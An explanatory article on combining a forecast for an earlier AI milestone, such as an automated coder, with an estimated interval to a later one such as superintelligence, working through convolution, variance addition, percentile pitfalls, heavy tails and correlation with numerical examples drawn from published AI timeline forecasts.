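# Combining an AI milestone forecast with an interval estimate: how the uncertainty adds up

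## The two estimates and why they are combined

A forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually gives the date of one milestone, a defined level of AI capability or impact. Planners often need the date of a later one. A common way to get it is to add an estimate of the time between the two milestones to the forecast for the earlier one, which produces a chained forecast. Many chained forecasts start when AI can do all the programming at an AI company and end at artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

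The two estimates are combined because forecasts end at different milestones. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, covers the time until AI does almost all the research at AI companies. The model leaves out the step from there to ASI because it treats programming and research judgement as a single skill. A ministry that wants to be ready before ASI exists therefore has to add an estimate for that step. If it adds about two years, it will plan for 2034.

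Which date matters depends on the decision. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several dates that people tend to confuse, including the first system with a given capability, the first impact on the physical world, the point when humans are effectively out of the loop in AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He sees good reasons to care about each, but published forecasts cover only some of them.

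### Reading an arrival distribution

An AI milestone's arrival date depends on quantities that nobody knows well, and modest disagreements about them move the date a long way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Their milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August 2026, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

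Changing either input alone moves the date. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, after a correction, gave a doubling time of about three and a half months, which moves the date to November 2027. If the doubling time is kept at five months but today's uplift is set to 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, the AC arrives in the spring of 2030. In more elaborate models, the date can change even more. METR notes that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model, the full simulation of AI progress from Kokotajlo's group, could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

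A careful forecast of a date is a distribution, which assigns a probability to every span of dates in which the milestone might arrive. Forecasters often report it as a cumulative probability, the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date. This probability cannot fall as the date moves later, and it need not reach 100%, since the milestone may never arrive.

Brendan Halstead's August 2026 forecast for the AC is a convenient example. With his inputs, the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He saw two reasons to expect an earlier date. Early test results suggested that a current model already matched expert humans at some kinds of research judgement, and he expected more spending on data centres than the AI Futures Model's inputs allowed for. But he also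 thought that poor judgement or misalignment in AI systems might become the bottleneck, and that unknown factors should push the median later. His cut nearly doubled the chance that the AC comes after January 2035 or never, from a little over 10% to 20%.

Together with the percentiles on the chart that Lifland and colleagues published, Halstead's adjusted forecast looks like this:

| Date | Chance that the AC has arrived by then | Chance that it arrives between the previous date and this one |
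|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| January 2029 | 50% | 40% |
| January 2030 | 60% | 10% |
| January 2035 | 80% | 20% |
| January 2050 | 90% | 10% |
| Later or never | – | 10% |

The median is the date with half the probability on either side of it, here January 2029. The forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival by the 10th percentile date and a 90% chance by the 90th percentile date. The 80% range is the time between them. Halstead's covers 23 years, from January 2027 to January 2050, and is very lopsided, with two years before the median and 21 after it. The AI Futures Project explained that this is partly because growth in computing power and human labour slows further into the future, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed covers more calendar years.

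The table also gives conditional probabilities. If there is no AC by January 2030, 40 percentage points of probability remain, and 20 of them fall before January 2035. Halstead's forecast would then imply a 50% chance of an AC within the next five years, assuming he had learned nothing else in the meantime.

A median alone doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. Kokotajlo's 80% range in the same post runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Eli Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Their medians, November 2027 and January 2030, are a little over two years apart, but their 90th percentiles are about forty years apart. Readers also confuse the median with the mode, the most likely year. In a forecast with a long tail of later dates, the mode usually comes before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later had to add a note to *AI 2027*, their scenario of rapid AI progress,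 clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Every arrival distribution also depends on assumptions. The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the 2025 scenario, also excluded catastrophes such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and significant supply chain disruptions. Someone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely should expect the AC later than Halstead's figures suggest. They should also check that any interval they add uses the same assumption, since a slowdown could lengthen the interval too.

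Finally, a distribution describes what a forecaster believed on a particular day. The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers, a step beyond the AC, would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was an estimate from METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The group inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even its most aggressive model-based forecast from August had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4%. Halstead's table is still a useful example, but it no longer reflects his view.

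### Adding the interval

Let T1 stand for the arrival date of the earlier milestone, D for the interval from the earlier milestone to the later one, and T2 for the date of the later milestone. Then

T2 = T1 + D.

The equation is true by definition, but T1 and D are both uncertain. When the earlier milestone is already a high level of AI capability and the later one is much higher, forecasters call the period between them takeoff, and a fast takeoff means a short D.

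Adding exactly two years to Halstead's forecast, on the basis of "and then about two years", treats D as a known number. Every date in the table moves two years later, so the median becomes January 2031 and the 80% range becomes January 2029 to January 2052, which is still 23 years wide. Few people who say "about two years" are sure it will be exactly two. If pressed, they might say anything from a few months to a decade, and in that case D needs its own distribution. The width of T2 then depends on the width of D and on whether D tends to be short when T1 is early.

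A journey to work has the same structure. Suppose a train reaches the station at 8:00 on half the days and at 8:20 on the other half. A bus leaves as soon as the train arrives and takes either 20 or 40 minutes to reach the office, with equal probability. T1 is the train's arrival time, D is the length of the bus ride, and T2 is the arrival time at the office.

The train arrives at 8:10 on average, and each day it comes either 10 minutes before or 10 minutes after that. The variance is the average of the squared distances from the average, here 100 square minutes. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 10 minutes, and it measures how far a typical day is from the average. The bus ride takes 30 minutes on average, also with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Standard deviations are easier to picture because they are in minutes or years, but variances are easier to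 use when calculating with sums.

Now consider how the train and the bus might go together:

- If the causes of delay on the railway have nothing to do with traffic on the roads, T1 and D are independent: knowing when the train came in tells the commuter nothing about the bus. The commuter reaches the office at 8:20 on a quarter of days, at 8:40 on half and at 9:00 on a quarter.
- If snow causes all the delays and slows the train and the bus on the same days, a late train always goes with a slow bus. The commuter arrives at 8:20 on half of all days and at 9:00 on the other half, and never at 8:40.
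- If the bus company sends an express whenever the train is late, and only then, a late train always goes with a fast bus. The commuter arrives at 8:40 every day.

The train and the bus each behave the same way on their own in all three cases. Only the link between them differs, and depending on that link, the arrival time at the office ranges from perfectly predictable to very uncertain.

Correlation measures such a link on a scale from −1 to +1. It is +1 in the snow example, 0 when the delays are independent, and −1 in the express bus example. In forecasts of AI milestones, a positive correlation between T1 and D means that the earlier the arrival, the shorter the interval tends to be.

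Correlation does not capture every link between two quantities. Suppose the bus takes exactly 30 minutes after a punctual train, and either 20 or 40 minutes, with equal probability, after a late one. The average ride is 30 minutes in both cases, so the correlation is zero, but a commuter whose train is late knows that the ride has become less predictable. Dependence is the broader term for any relation in which knowing T1 changes what one should believe about D.

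Standard deviations describe uncertainty about trains better than uncertainty about the AC. In a normal (symmetrical, bell-shaped) distribution, the 80% range is about 2.6 standard deviations wide, so it is easy to convert one measure into the other. That conversion doesn't work for Halstead's forecast, because a tenth of its probability lies beyond January 2050 with no stated end. Any standard deviation would depend mostly on what one assumed about that tenth, while an 80% range doesn't depend on that assumption.

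### The pairs of milestones

Four pairs matter most in the published forecasts:

- Superhuman coder (SC) to ASI, in the forecasts behind AI 2027. As *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* defines it, a company with an SC could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each doing the coding work of AI research at 30 times the speed.
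- AC to ASI, in the AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues describe the AC as similar to the SC but somewhat weaker.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), in the November 2026 forecasts. With a SAR, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI; a TED-AI equals or outdoes the leading human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work.
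- AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily automate 100%, in Tom Davidson's work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and requires enough computing power to replace every human who does them.

These intervals are not interchangeable. The interval from 20% to 100% of tasks starts much earlier in AI development than the interval from AC to ASI. If a forecaster combines T1 from one pair with D from another, later calculations cannot correct the error.

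A reader of any T2 forecast needs to know how wide the distribution is and what the forecaster has assumed about the link between T1 and D. Halstead's August figures show how much the answers can affect the chance that ASI, taken as the later milestone, arrives before January 2029. If D is exactly two years, the AC has to arrive before January 2027, and the chance is 10%. If D is equally likely to be six months or three and a half years, its average is still two years, but the chance depends on the link with T1. It is about 20% if D is independent of T1, and about 40% if the short interval goes with every AC arrival before the median and the long one with every arrival after it. With that link reversed, it is zero. The 20% and 40% figures assume that Halstead's probability for 2027 and 2028 is spread evenly over those two years. The inputs are invented, but all four results are compatible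 with an interval of "about two years".

Forecasters disagree about how far news about the SAR should move the forecast for the TED-AI. The November update put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, largely because of METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, and so bears on the date of the SAR. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt that the step from the SAR to the TED-AI will be quick, because they think it will have to wait for things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. Mowshowitz expects this step to be quick, since a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI. Tadepalli takes no firm position on how long the step will last, but he argues that METR's findings give no reason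 to shorten it, so news that brings the SAR forward by a year should bring the TED-AI forward by only a year.

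## How much spread an independent interval adds

Tadepalli argues that news that brings the SAR forward by a year gives no reason to change the estimate of the next step. If so, T1 and D are independent as far as that news goes. Many forecasters assume independence without noticing, because they write down a distribution for T1 and another for D, then combine them without asking how the two are related. If T1 and D are independent, their distributions determine the distribution of T2.

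### From two distributions to one

Suppose a forecaster gives the earlier milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, 50% in 2029 and 20% in 2030. The interval lasts one year with probability 50%, two years with probability 30% and three years with probability 20%. The later milestone can then fall in 2030 in two ways: arrival in 2028 plus two years (30% × 30% = 9%), or arrival in 2029 plus one year (50% × 50% = 25%). The total is 34%. Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only because T1 and D are independent. The full calculation looks like this:

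| T1 | T2 in 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (30%) | 15% | 9% | 6% | – | – |
| 2029 (50%) | – | 25% | 15% | 10% | – |
| 2030 (20%) | – | – | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Total | 15% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 4% |

Each row is the distribution of the interval, moved so that it starts at one possible arrival date and scaled down by the probability of that date. The bottom row adds the copies together. Mathematicians call this calculation a convolution. For dates on a continuous scale, the textbook chapter *Sums of Independent Random Variables* gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

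f_T2(t) = ∫ f_T1(s) · f_D(t − s) ds.

Here f is a probability density, the height of the distribution's curve at a given date. The formula extends the table to infinitely many rows, one for each possible arrival date s. Each row starts the interval distribution at s and weights it by the probability density at s, and the formula adds up the rows. The two distributions can be combined in either order, and a forecaster with a chain of three or more milestones can repeat the step for each further interval.

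Few pairs of distributions give a tidy formula for T2, so in practice people simulate. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which writes international guidance on uncertainty in measurement, describes a general procedure in *Evaluation of measurement data*, JCGM (2008). For a chained forecast it comes down to four steps:

1. Draw a date for T1 at random from its distribution.
2. Draw a length for D at random from its distribution, without regard to the date just drawn.
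3. Add the two.
4. Repeat 100,000 times, sort the totals from earliest to latest, and read off the percentiles. The 10,000th total is the 10th percentile, the 50,000th is the median and the 90,000th is the 90th percentile.

With 100,000 draws, the simulated chance that T2 comes before a given date will usually be within about 0.2 percentage points of the exact answer. That is plenty for almost any AI forecast, since the inputs are much less certain than that. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

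### Variances add, standard deviations do not

In any one draw, let a be the distance of T1 from its average and b the distance of D from its average, counting early or short as negative. T2 is then a + b away from its own average, and

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

Averaged over all draws, the left side is the variance of T2, and the first two terms on the right are the variances of T1 and D. The remaining term is twice the average of ab. Under independence it is zero, because whatever value a takes, b averages out to nothing. (If early arrival goes with a short interval, the term is positive and T2 is wider.) So

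variance of T2 = variance of T1 + variance of D.

When the train and bus delays are independent, the variance of the arrival time at the office is 100 + 100 = 200 square minutes, so the standard deviation is about 14 minutes. Adding the two standard deviations would give 20 minutes.

Suppose an AI forecast gives T1 a standard deviation of 5 years and D one of 2 years. The variances, 25 and 4, sum to 29, so T2 has a standard deviation of about 5.4 years, only 8% more than T1. The calculation is the same as finding the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 5 and 2, which is only slightly longer than the side of 5.

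The increase depends only on how the two standard deviations compare. With k = sd(D)/sd(T1),

sd(T2)/sd(T1) = √(1 + k²).

| k | sd of D, if T1 has 5 years | sd of T2 | Increase over T1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 years | 5.02 years | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 1 year | 5.10 years | 2% |
| 0.4 | 2 years | 5.39 years | 8% |
| 0.6 | 3 years | 5.83 years | 17% |
| 1 | 5 years | 7.07 years | 41% |
| 2 | 10 years | 11.18 years | 124% |

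For small k the increase is roughly k²/2, so halving the interval's standard deviation cuts its contribution to about a quarter. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2012), a guide for analytical chemists, relies on this when it advises that components less than a third the size of the largest need no detailed evaluation unless there are many of them. One independent component a third the size of the largest increases the overall standard deviation by about 5%.

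There are three reasons to be careful about putting all the forecasting effort into T1, even if independence holds and a short interval seems to add almost no spread by that standard.

The table covers only the width of T2. The average date still moves by the full average length of the interval, so a two-year error in that length causes a two-year error in the forecast, however small k is.

The ratio k also changes as the earlier milestone gets closer. If new evidence cuts the standard deviation of T1 from 5 years to 1 while that of D stays at 2, k rises from 0.4 to 2. The interval then more than doubles the spread, whereas before it added only 8%. Once the earlier milestone has arrived, all the remaining uncertainty is about the interval. D therefore matters a good deal more than the 8% suggests to an organisation that plans to act only after the AC exists.

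A forecaster can also assume independence between stages within D. Suppose D is a single step with an average of 5 years and a standard deviation of 5 years. A forecaster splits it into four stages, each with an average and a standard deviation of 1.25 years, and draws the stages independently. The average of D is still 5 years, but its standard deviation falls to 2.5 (four variances of 1.5625 sum to 6.25). If T1 has a standard deviation of 5 years, that of T2 falls from 7.1 to 5.6. The range narrows because of the independence assumption, without any new evidence about AI, so it is justified only if a delay in one stage doesn't help predict the length of the next.

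### Why medians and percentiles do not add

Published forecasts mostly give medians and 80% ranges. If two quantities are independent, adding these figures directly (median to median, 10th percentile to 10th, 90th to 90th) usually gives the wrong answer, sometimes by several years.

The exponential distribution is a good test because the exact answer is known. It describes the wait for an event that, if it hasn't happened yet, is equally likely to happen in any month. Let T1, counted in years from today, and D both be exponential with an average of 5 years. Most waits are shorter than the average and a few are much longer, so the median is only 3.5 years. The textbook formula for the sum of two such waits gives T2 a density of (t/25)·e^(−t/5), and the chance that T2 comes within t years is 1 − (1 + t/5)·e^(−t/5).

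| Years from today | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 alone (D has the same figures) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| T2, with T1 and D independent | 2.7 | 8.4 | 19.4 | 16.8 |
| Percentile added to percentile | 1.1 | 6.9 | 23.0 | 22.0 |

T2 comes within 1.1 years only if both waits are short. If the waits are independent, the chance of this is about 2%, not the 10% that adding percentiles implies. T2 takes more than 23 years only if at least one wait is very long, and the other is unlikely to be very long too, so the chance is 5.6%. The sum of the medians, 6.9 years, is also too low to be the median for T2, which has only a 40% chance of arriving by then.

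The median moves because medians, unlike averages, don't always add. Each wait has an average 1.5 years above its median. T2 is the sum of two independent waits, and its average of 10 years is only 1.6 years above its median of 8.4. That gap would be 3.1 years if medians added, but the sum is less lopsided than that.

Adding percentiles would be correct if T1 and D had perfect positive dependence. They would then always have the same rank, so the earliest 10% of arrivals would go with the shortest 10% of intervals, and so on. A figure in the U.S. Geological Survey's *Scientific Investigations Report 2007–5185* (2007) shows two hypothetical normal distributions added once with members paired at random and once with members paired by rank. Both sums had the same average, but the ranked sum was wider, and its 95th percentile equalled the sum of the two distributions' 95th percentiles. In a spreadsheet,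 sorting the T1 and D columns separately before adding them accidentally replaces independence with perfect dependence.

For quantities that cannot be negative, no other relation between T1 and D makes every percentile add up. Mohammed (2025) proved this for insurance losses in *VaR at Its Extremes*, and the mathematics also applies to waiting times. He also showed that if the sum of the percentiles is too high at one level, it must be too low at another. Imamura and Kato had reached a similar result in *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* (2025), but only for quantities with a finite average. In the exponential example, percentile addition gives dates that are too early below about the 72nd percentile and too late above it. It therefore exaggerates the chances of both a very early and a very late T2, so it is not useful to call the method simply "conservative".

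The sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal. Their medians add, because a normal distribution's median equals its average, but their other percentiles don't. The width of the sum's 80% range is the square root of the sum of the two squared widths, and standard deviations combine the same way. If the standard deviation is 5 years for T1 and 2 years for the interval, the 80% range widens from 12.8 years for T1 to 13.8 for T2. This shortcut is risky for skewed distributions. For the two exponential waits, a normal distribution with the correct average and standard deviation would have an 80% range of 0.9 to 19.1 years. The upper end is nearly right, but the lower end implies a 10% chance that T2 arrives within a year, and the true chance is under 2%.

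### What a single number does

The earlier calculation with Halstead's forecast added a fixed number of years. This is a convolution with an interval whose standard deviation is zero, so it shifted the distribution without changing its spread. A fixed interval is also the only kind where dependence doesn't matter, because a constant cannot vary with T1.

When k is small, replacing D with its average is often good enough for the middle of the distribution, but it can distort the rest. In the exponential example, where k is 1, fixing D at its average of 5 years gives T2 a median of 8.5 years, very close to the correct 8.4, but the 80% range becomes 5.5 to 16.5 years instead of 2.7 to 19.4. The fixed interval also rules out the later milestone arriving in the next five years, which has a 26% chance under the independent sum. That chance is probably the most important number in the forecast for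 anyone deciding how much to prepare for an early ASI.

The single number the forecaster picks also matters. If "about four years" stands for the median of D, 3.5 years, then T2 gets a median of 6.9, which is a year and a half too early. Adding the average of D gives T2 the correct average but doesn't guarantee the correct median, as the small difference between 8.5 and 8.4 shows. freerangestats.info's *Perturbing a non-symmetrical probability distribution* (2024) explores how random noise can move the median of a distribution without changing its average. Someone who changes "exactly two years" to "two years on average" should therefore recalculate the median of T2, which will probably move a little.

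### Skewed and heavy-tailed intervals

An interval can't be shorter than zero but could be very long, so most plausible distributions for D are skewed. Many are also heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the chance of extreme lengths falls off more slowly than in an exponential distribution. Standard deviations are then a poor guide to the spread of T2.

Suppose a forecaster says that D has a median of 2 years and a 10% chance of exceeding 10 years. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of D is normal, fits both figures and has a mean of 4.4 years and a standard deviation of 8.6 years. If T1 is normal with a standard deviation of 5 years, the rule for variances gives T2 a standard deviation of 10 years, twice that of T1. But the 80% range of T2 is only about 30% wider than that of T1. This is because a small number of extremely long intervals account for most of the variance, and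 they lie beyond the 90th percentile, where they have little effect on the 80% range. Any statement of how much uncertainty the interval adds therefore needs to specify the measure.

A Pareto distribution also fits the same two figures. Its chance of exceeding x is (θ/x)^α, where θ is the smallest possible value and α is the tail parameter. With both set to 1, the chance of exceeding x years is 1/x, which gives 50% at 2 years and 10% at 10. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) notes that the average is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. There is then no standard deviation, so k can't be calculated and the table of ratios can't be used. In a simulation, the average of the draws never settles, however many the forecaster makes. The lognormal and the Pareto differ mainly at lengths that few forecasters have considered. The 99th percentile is 37 years for the lognormal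 and 100 years for the Pareto. A median and a 90th percentile aren't enough to tell which distribution the forecaster believes.

Tails this heavy can also reverse the usual rule that independence gives a narrower range than perfect positive dependence. Chen and colleagues proved that when independent quantities all have the same Pareto distribution with an infinite average, every percentile of their sum is higher than the sum of their percentiles. If T1 and D both follow the distribution above, adding their percentiles, which assumes perfect positive dependence, gives 2.2, 4 and 20 years for the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile. Under independence the figures are 2.6, 5.1 and 22.7 years, so the 80% range is wider, unlike in the exponential case. An infinite average for the time to an AI milestone is an extreme assumption, so this result is a poor guide to ordinary forecasts.

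The textbook chapter includes a more familiar exception, the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but with tails so heavy on both sides that it has no average. The sum of two independent Cauchy quantities has an 80% range as wide as their two 80% ranges combined, so the square-root rule does not hold. A Cauchy quantity can be negative, which makes it unsuitable for D, but a forecaster might use one for the error in an estimated date.

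When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the most likely explanation is that one of them is very large. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) describes this as the principle of a single big jump. With many light-tailed distributions, both quantities contribute about equally. The principle doesn't require an infinite average, and *The principle of a single big jump* includes the lognormal among the distributions it covers. In the Pareto example, the chance that T2 takes more than 100 years is 2.1%, and in about 95% of those cases either T1 or D exceeds 100 years on its own. The late end of such a forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whichever input has the heavier tail. If the distribution for T1 already includes a substantial chance of arrival after 2070, a modest interval will hardly change the late end, and refining the interval's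 upper percentiles is wasted effort.

Percentiles remain usable in all these cases. JCGM notes that some distributions have no average or standard deviation, but that one can always find a range containing the result with a stated probability. The type of range needs stating too, because a skewed distribution has more than one 80% range. For a single exponential wait averaging 5 years, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 0.5 to 11.5 years, while the shortest range containing 80% of the probability is 0 to 8.0 years.

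If a forecast includes some chance that a milestone never arrives, its higher percentiles may not exist. Suppose T1 has a 10% chance of never happening and D independently has a 10% chance of never ending. T2 then arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so it has a median but no 90th percentile. A simulation can place the "never" draws at the end of the sorted list. Leaving them out would make every percentile too early, because the result would then assume that T2 arrives. The forecaster should separately report the 19% chance that T2 never arrives, along with its chance of arriving by the dates that matter for the decision.

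## What correlation does to the spread and the tails

Independence removed one term from the variance of T2: twice the average of ab, where a and b are the distances of T1 and D from their averages. The average of ab is the covariance of T1 and D. The full rule, which holds for any relation between the two, is

Var(T2) = Var(T1) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(T1, D).

Covariance is measured in square years, so it is hard to judge. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ, and the last term becomes 2ρ · sd(T1) · sd(D). With standard deviations of 5 years for T1 and 2 years for D, the variance of T2 is 25 + 4 + 20ρ.

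| Correlation between T1 and D | Variance of T2 (square years) | Standard deviation of T2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 19 | 4.4 years |
| 0 | 29 | 5.4 years |
| 0.2 | 33 | 5.7 years |
| 0.5 | 39 | 6.2 years |
| 1 | 49 | 7 years |

At a correlation of 1, the standard deviations add. At −0.2, the covariance term cancels the interval's variance, so T2 is exactly as uncertain as T1. Below −0.2, T2 is less uncertain than T1, even though it includes the uncertain interval. This is a milder version of the express bus example, since a late T1 tends to be followed by a short interval that makes up part of the delay.

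A forecaster who ignores correlation is assuming it is zero. Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, makes this point about cost estimates at the US Missile Defense Agency, where analysts add up the uncertain costs of a system's parts. He considers zero the wrong choice because the same budget cut or design change usually affects many parts at once.

### Why a short interval makes correlation more important

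With k = sd(D)/sd(T1) as before,

sd(T2)/sd(T1) = √(1 + 2ρk + k²),

which for small k is roughly 1 + ρk + (1 − ρ²)k²/2. The correlation enters through k itself, while an independent interval contributes only through k². As the interval's standard deviation shrinks, the independent contribution therefore vanishes much faster than the one from correlation.

| k | Increase over T1 alone if ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
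|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 41% | 55% | 73% | 100% |

In the example with 5 and 2 years, a correlation of 0.2 roughly doubles the added spread, from 0.39 to 0.74 years. In general, a correlation of k/2 doubles the interval's contribution to the variance. If k is 0.1, a correlation of 0.05 is enough, and few forecasters could tell 0.05 from zero. The total increase is still small in that case, but a forecaster can no longer cite the interval's small standard deviation as proof that it adds almost nothing. The advice to analytical chemists to skip components less than a third the size of the largest has the same problem. A component exactly a third the size of the largest adds 5% to the spread if it is independent and 20% if its correlation with the largest is 0.5.

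Correlation also matters more when there are more stages, because every pair of stages contributes a covariance. When a forecaster split an interval with a standard deviation of 5 years into four independent stages, the total standard deviation came out at 2.5 years. Four stages make six pairs. If every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the total standard deviation is 3.2 years, and at 0.5 it is 4.0. Estimates in Smart's field have many more parts. For a system with 100 equally uncertain parts and a true correlation of 0.2, an analyst who assumes independence understates the total standard deviation by almost 80%, compared with 9% for a system with two parts.

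The value of 0.2 is a common default in cost estimating. Smart traces it to Steve Book, who plotted the error caused by assuming zero correlation and found that the curve begins to flatten at a correlation of about 20%. Smart looked for a better default by treating every correlation between 0 and 1 as equally likely and minimising the average error. For long lists of parts, he got 25% when he measured the error relative to the true spread and 63% when he measured it relative to the assumed spread. For a sum of only two equally uncertain parts, his formulas give 46% and 54%. These defaults depend on the scoring rule and the length of the list, and they are not evidence of how AI milestones are related. In a chained forecast, 0.2 is useful for checking how sensitive the answer is to correlation, but a forecaster who believes in a particular correlation needs a reason based on AI development.

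### The early tail

Correlation has the most effect at the ends of the distribution. The US Government Accountability Office shows this in its guidance on project schedules, which have the same structure as a chained forecast because one activity starts when another ends. In a simulated schedule for building a house, the median completion date was 25 February when the durations were independent. Adding a 90% correlation between related trades moved the median by one day, to 24 February, but moved the 80th percentile by five days, from 4 to 9 March. *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation* (Henke, 2021) also finds that the error from a wrong correlation generally grows with distance from the 50% level.

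If T1 and D are jointly normal with standard deviations of 5 and 2 years, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.5 doesn't change the median of T2. The chance that T2 comes at least 5 years before its average rises by a fifth, from 17.7% to 21.2%. The chance that it comes at least 10 years before rises from 3.2% to 5.5%, and the chance for 15 years triples, from 0.27% to 0.82%.

An example shows where the extra probability comes from. Suppose the earlier milestone arrives in either 2028 or 2036, and the interval is either 1 year or 8 years, each with a probability of 50%. The later milestone can then arrive in 2029, 2036, 2037 or 2044. It arrives by 2030 only if an early arrival coincides with a short interval.

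| Share of early arrivals with the short interval | Correlation | T2 in 2029 | 2036 | 2037 | 2044 | Standard deviation of T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 years |
| 50% | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5.3 years |
| 80% | 0.6 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 6.7 years |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 7.5 years |

In every row, the average of T2 is 2036.5 and the later milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. Its chance of arriving by 2030 ranges from zero to 50% across the rows, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation varies too, but it understates the change in the tail. Going from independence to a correlation of 0.6 raises the standard deviation by 26% and the chance of arrival by 2030 by 60%.

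This chance matters to anyone who has to prepare, because an early arrival cuts preparations short. Suppose being ready by 2030 costs a ministry 30 units and being caught unprepared costs it 100. Getting ready is then worth the money if the chance of arrival by 2030 is above 30%. Under independence the chance is 25%, so the ministry would wait. In this example the chance is (1 + ρ)/4, so it passes 30% when the correlation passes 0.2. At a correlation of 0.6 it is 40%, which clearly favors acting now. The chance of arrival in 2044 grows by just as much, but preparing too early is a cheaper mistake, because the ministry has only spent the money too soon and has fourteen years to adjust.

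Correlation also changes how much warning the earlier milestone gives. If that milestone arrives in 2028 and the interval is independent, the ministry has 4.5 more years on average. At a correlation of 0.6 it has only 2.4, because 80% of early arrivals have the one-year interval. After a late arrival in 2036, the average wait at the same correlation is 6.6 years. The ministry therefore gets the least warning when it has also had the least time to prepare. A plan that starts only once the AC exists relies heavily on an early AC being followed by an interval of about average length.

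Dependence can change the chance of both outcomes by a much larger factor when each is rarer. If T1 has a 10% chance of being very early and D a 10% chance of being very short, independence gives a 1% chance of both. If half of all very early arrivals have a very short interval, the chance is 5%. It can be as high as 10%. Each forecast still gives 10% in all three cases, so checking the two separately would not reveal the difference.

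### How much a correlation leaves open

In the two-scenario example, the correlation determines the whole distribution of T2. That is a peculiarity of quantities with only two possible values. With three values each, it already fails. Let T1 be 2028, 2032 or 2036 and D be 1, 3 or 5 years, each with a probability of one third, and suppose they combine as follows:

| | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
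| 2028 | 2/9 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 2032 | 0 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| 2036 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 0 |

The correlation is zero, so T2 has the same average and standard deviation as under independence. But the chance that T2 comes by 2030 is 2/9 (22%), compared with 1/9 under independence, and the chance that it comes in 2041, the latest date possible under independence, is zero. A forecaster could correctly report that the two quantities are uncorrelated and still halve the estimated chance of an early ASI by treating them as independent.

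In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) tested how much knowing the correlation between two quantities narrows the range of possible distributions for their sum. Each quantity was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. Specifying a correlation of zero barely narrowed the range, and did not narrow it at all in the tails. A correlation of 0.5 narrowed it only slightly more. They conclude that a correlation constrains the sum least when it is near zero, because very many different relations between the quantities produce that value, and constrains it more when it is near −1 or 1.

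Correlations of exactly 1 or −1 are often impossible, though. A correlation of 1 requires D to be a straight-line function of T1, so the two distributions must have the same shape. If T1 is normal and D is lognormal with a median of 2 years and a 10% chance of exceeding 10, the correlation can't be higher than 0.64, even if earlier arrivals always come with shorter intervals. The correlation between two exponential waits can't fall below −0.64. A forecaster who gives a correlation of 0.6 for a heavily skewed interval may therefore be describing nearly the strongest link possible without realizing it.

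### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

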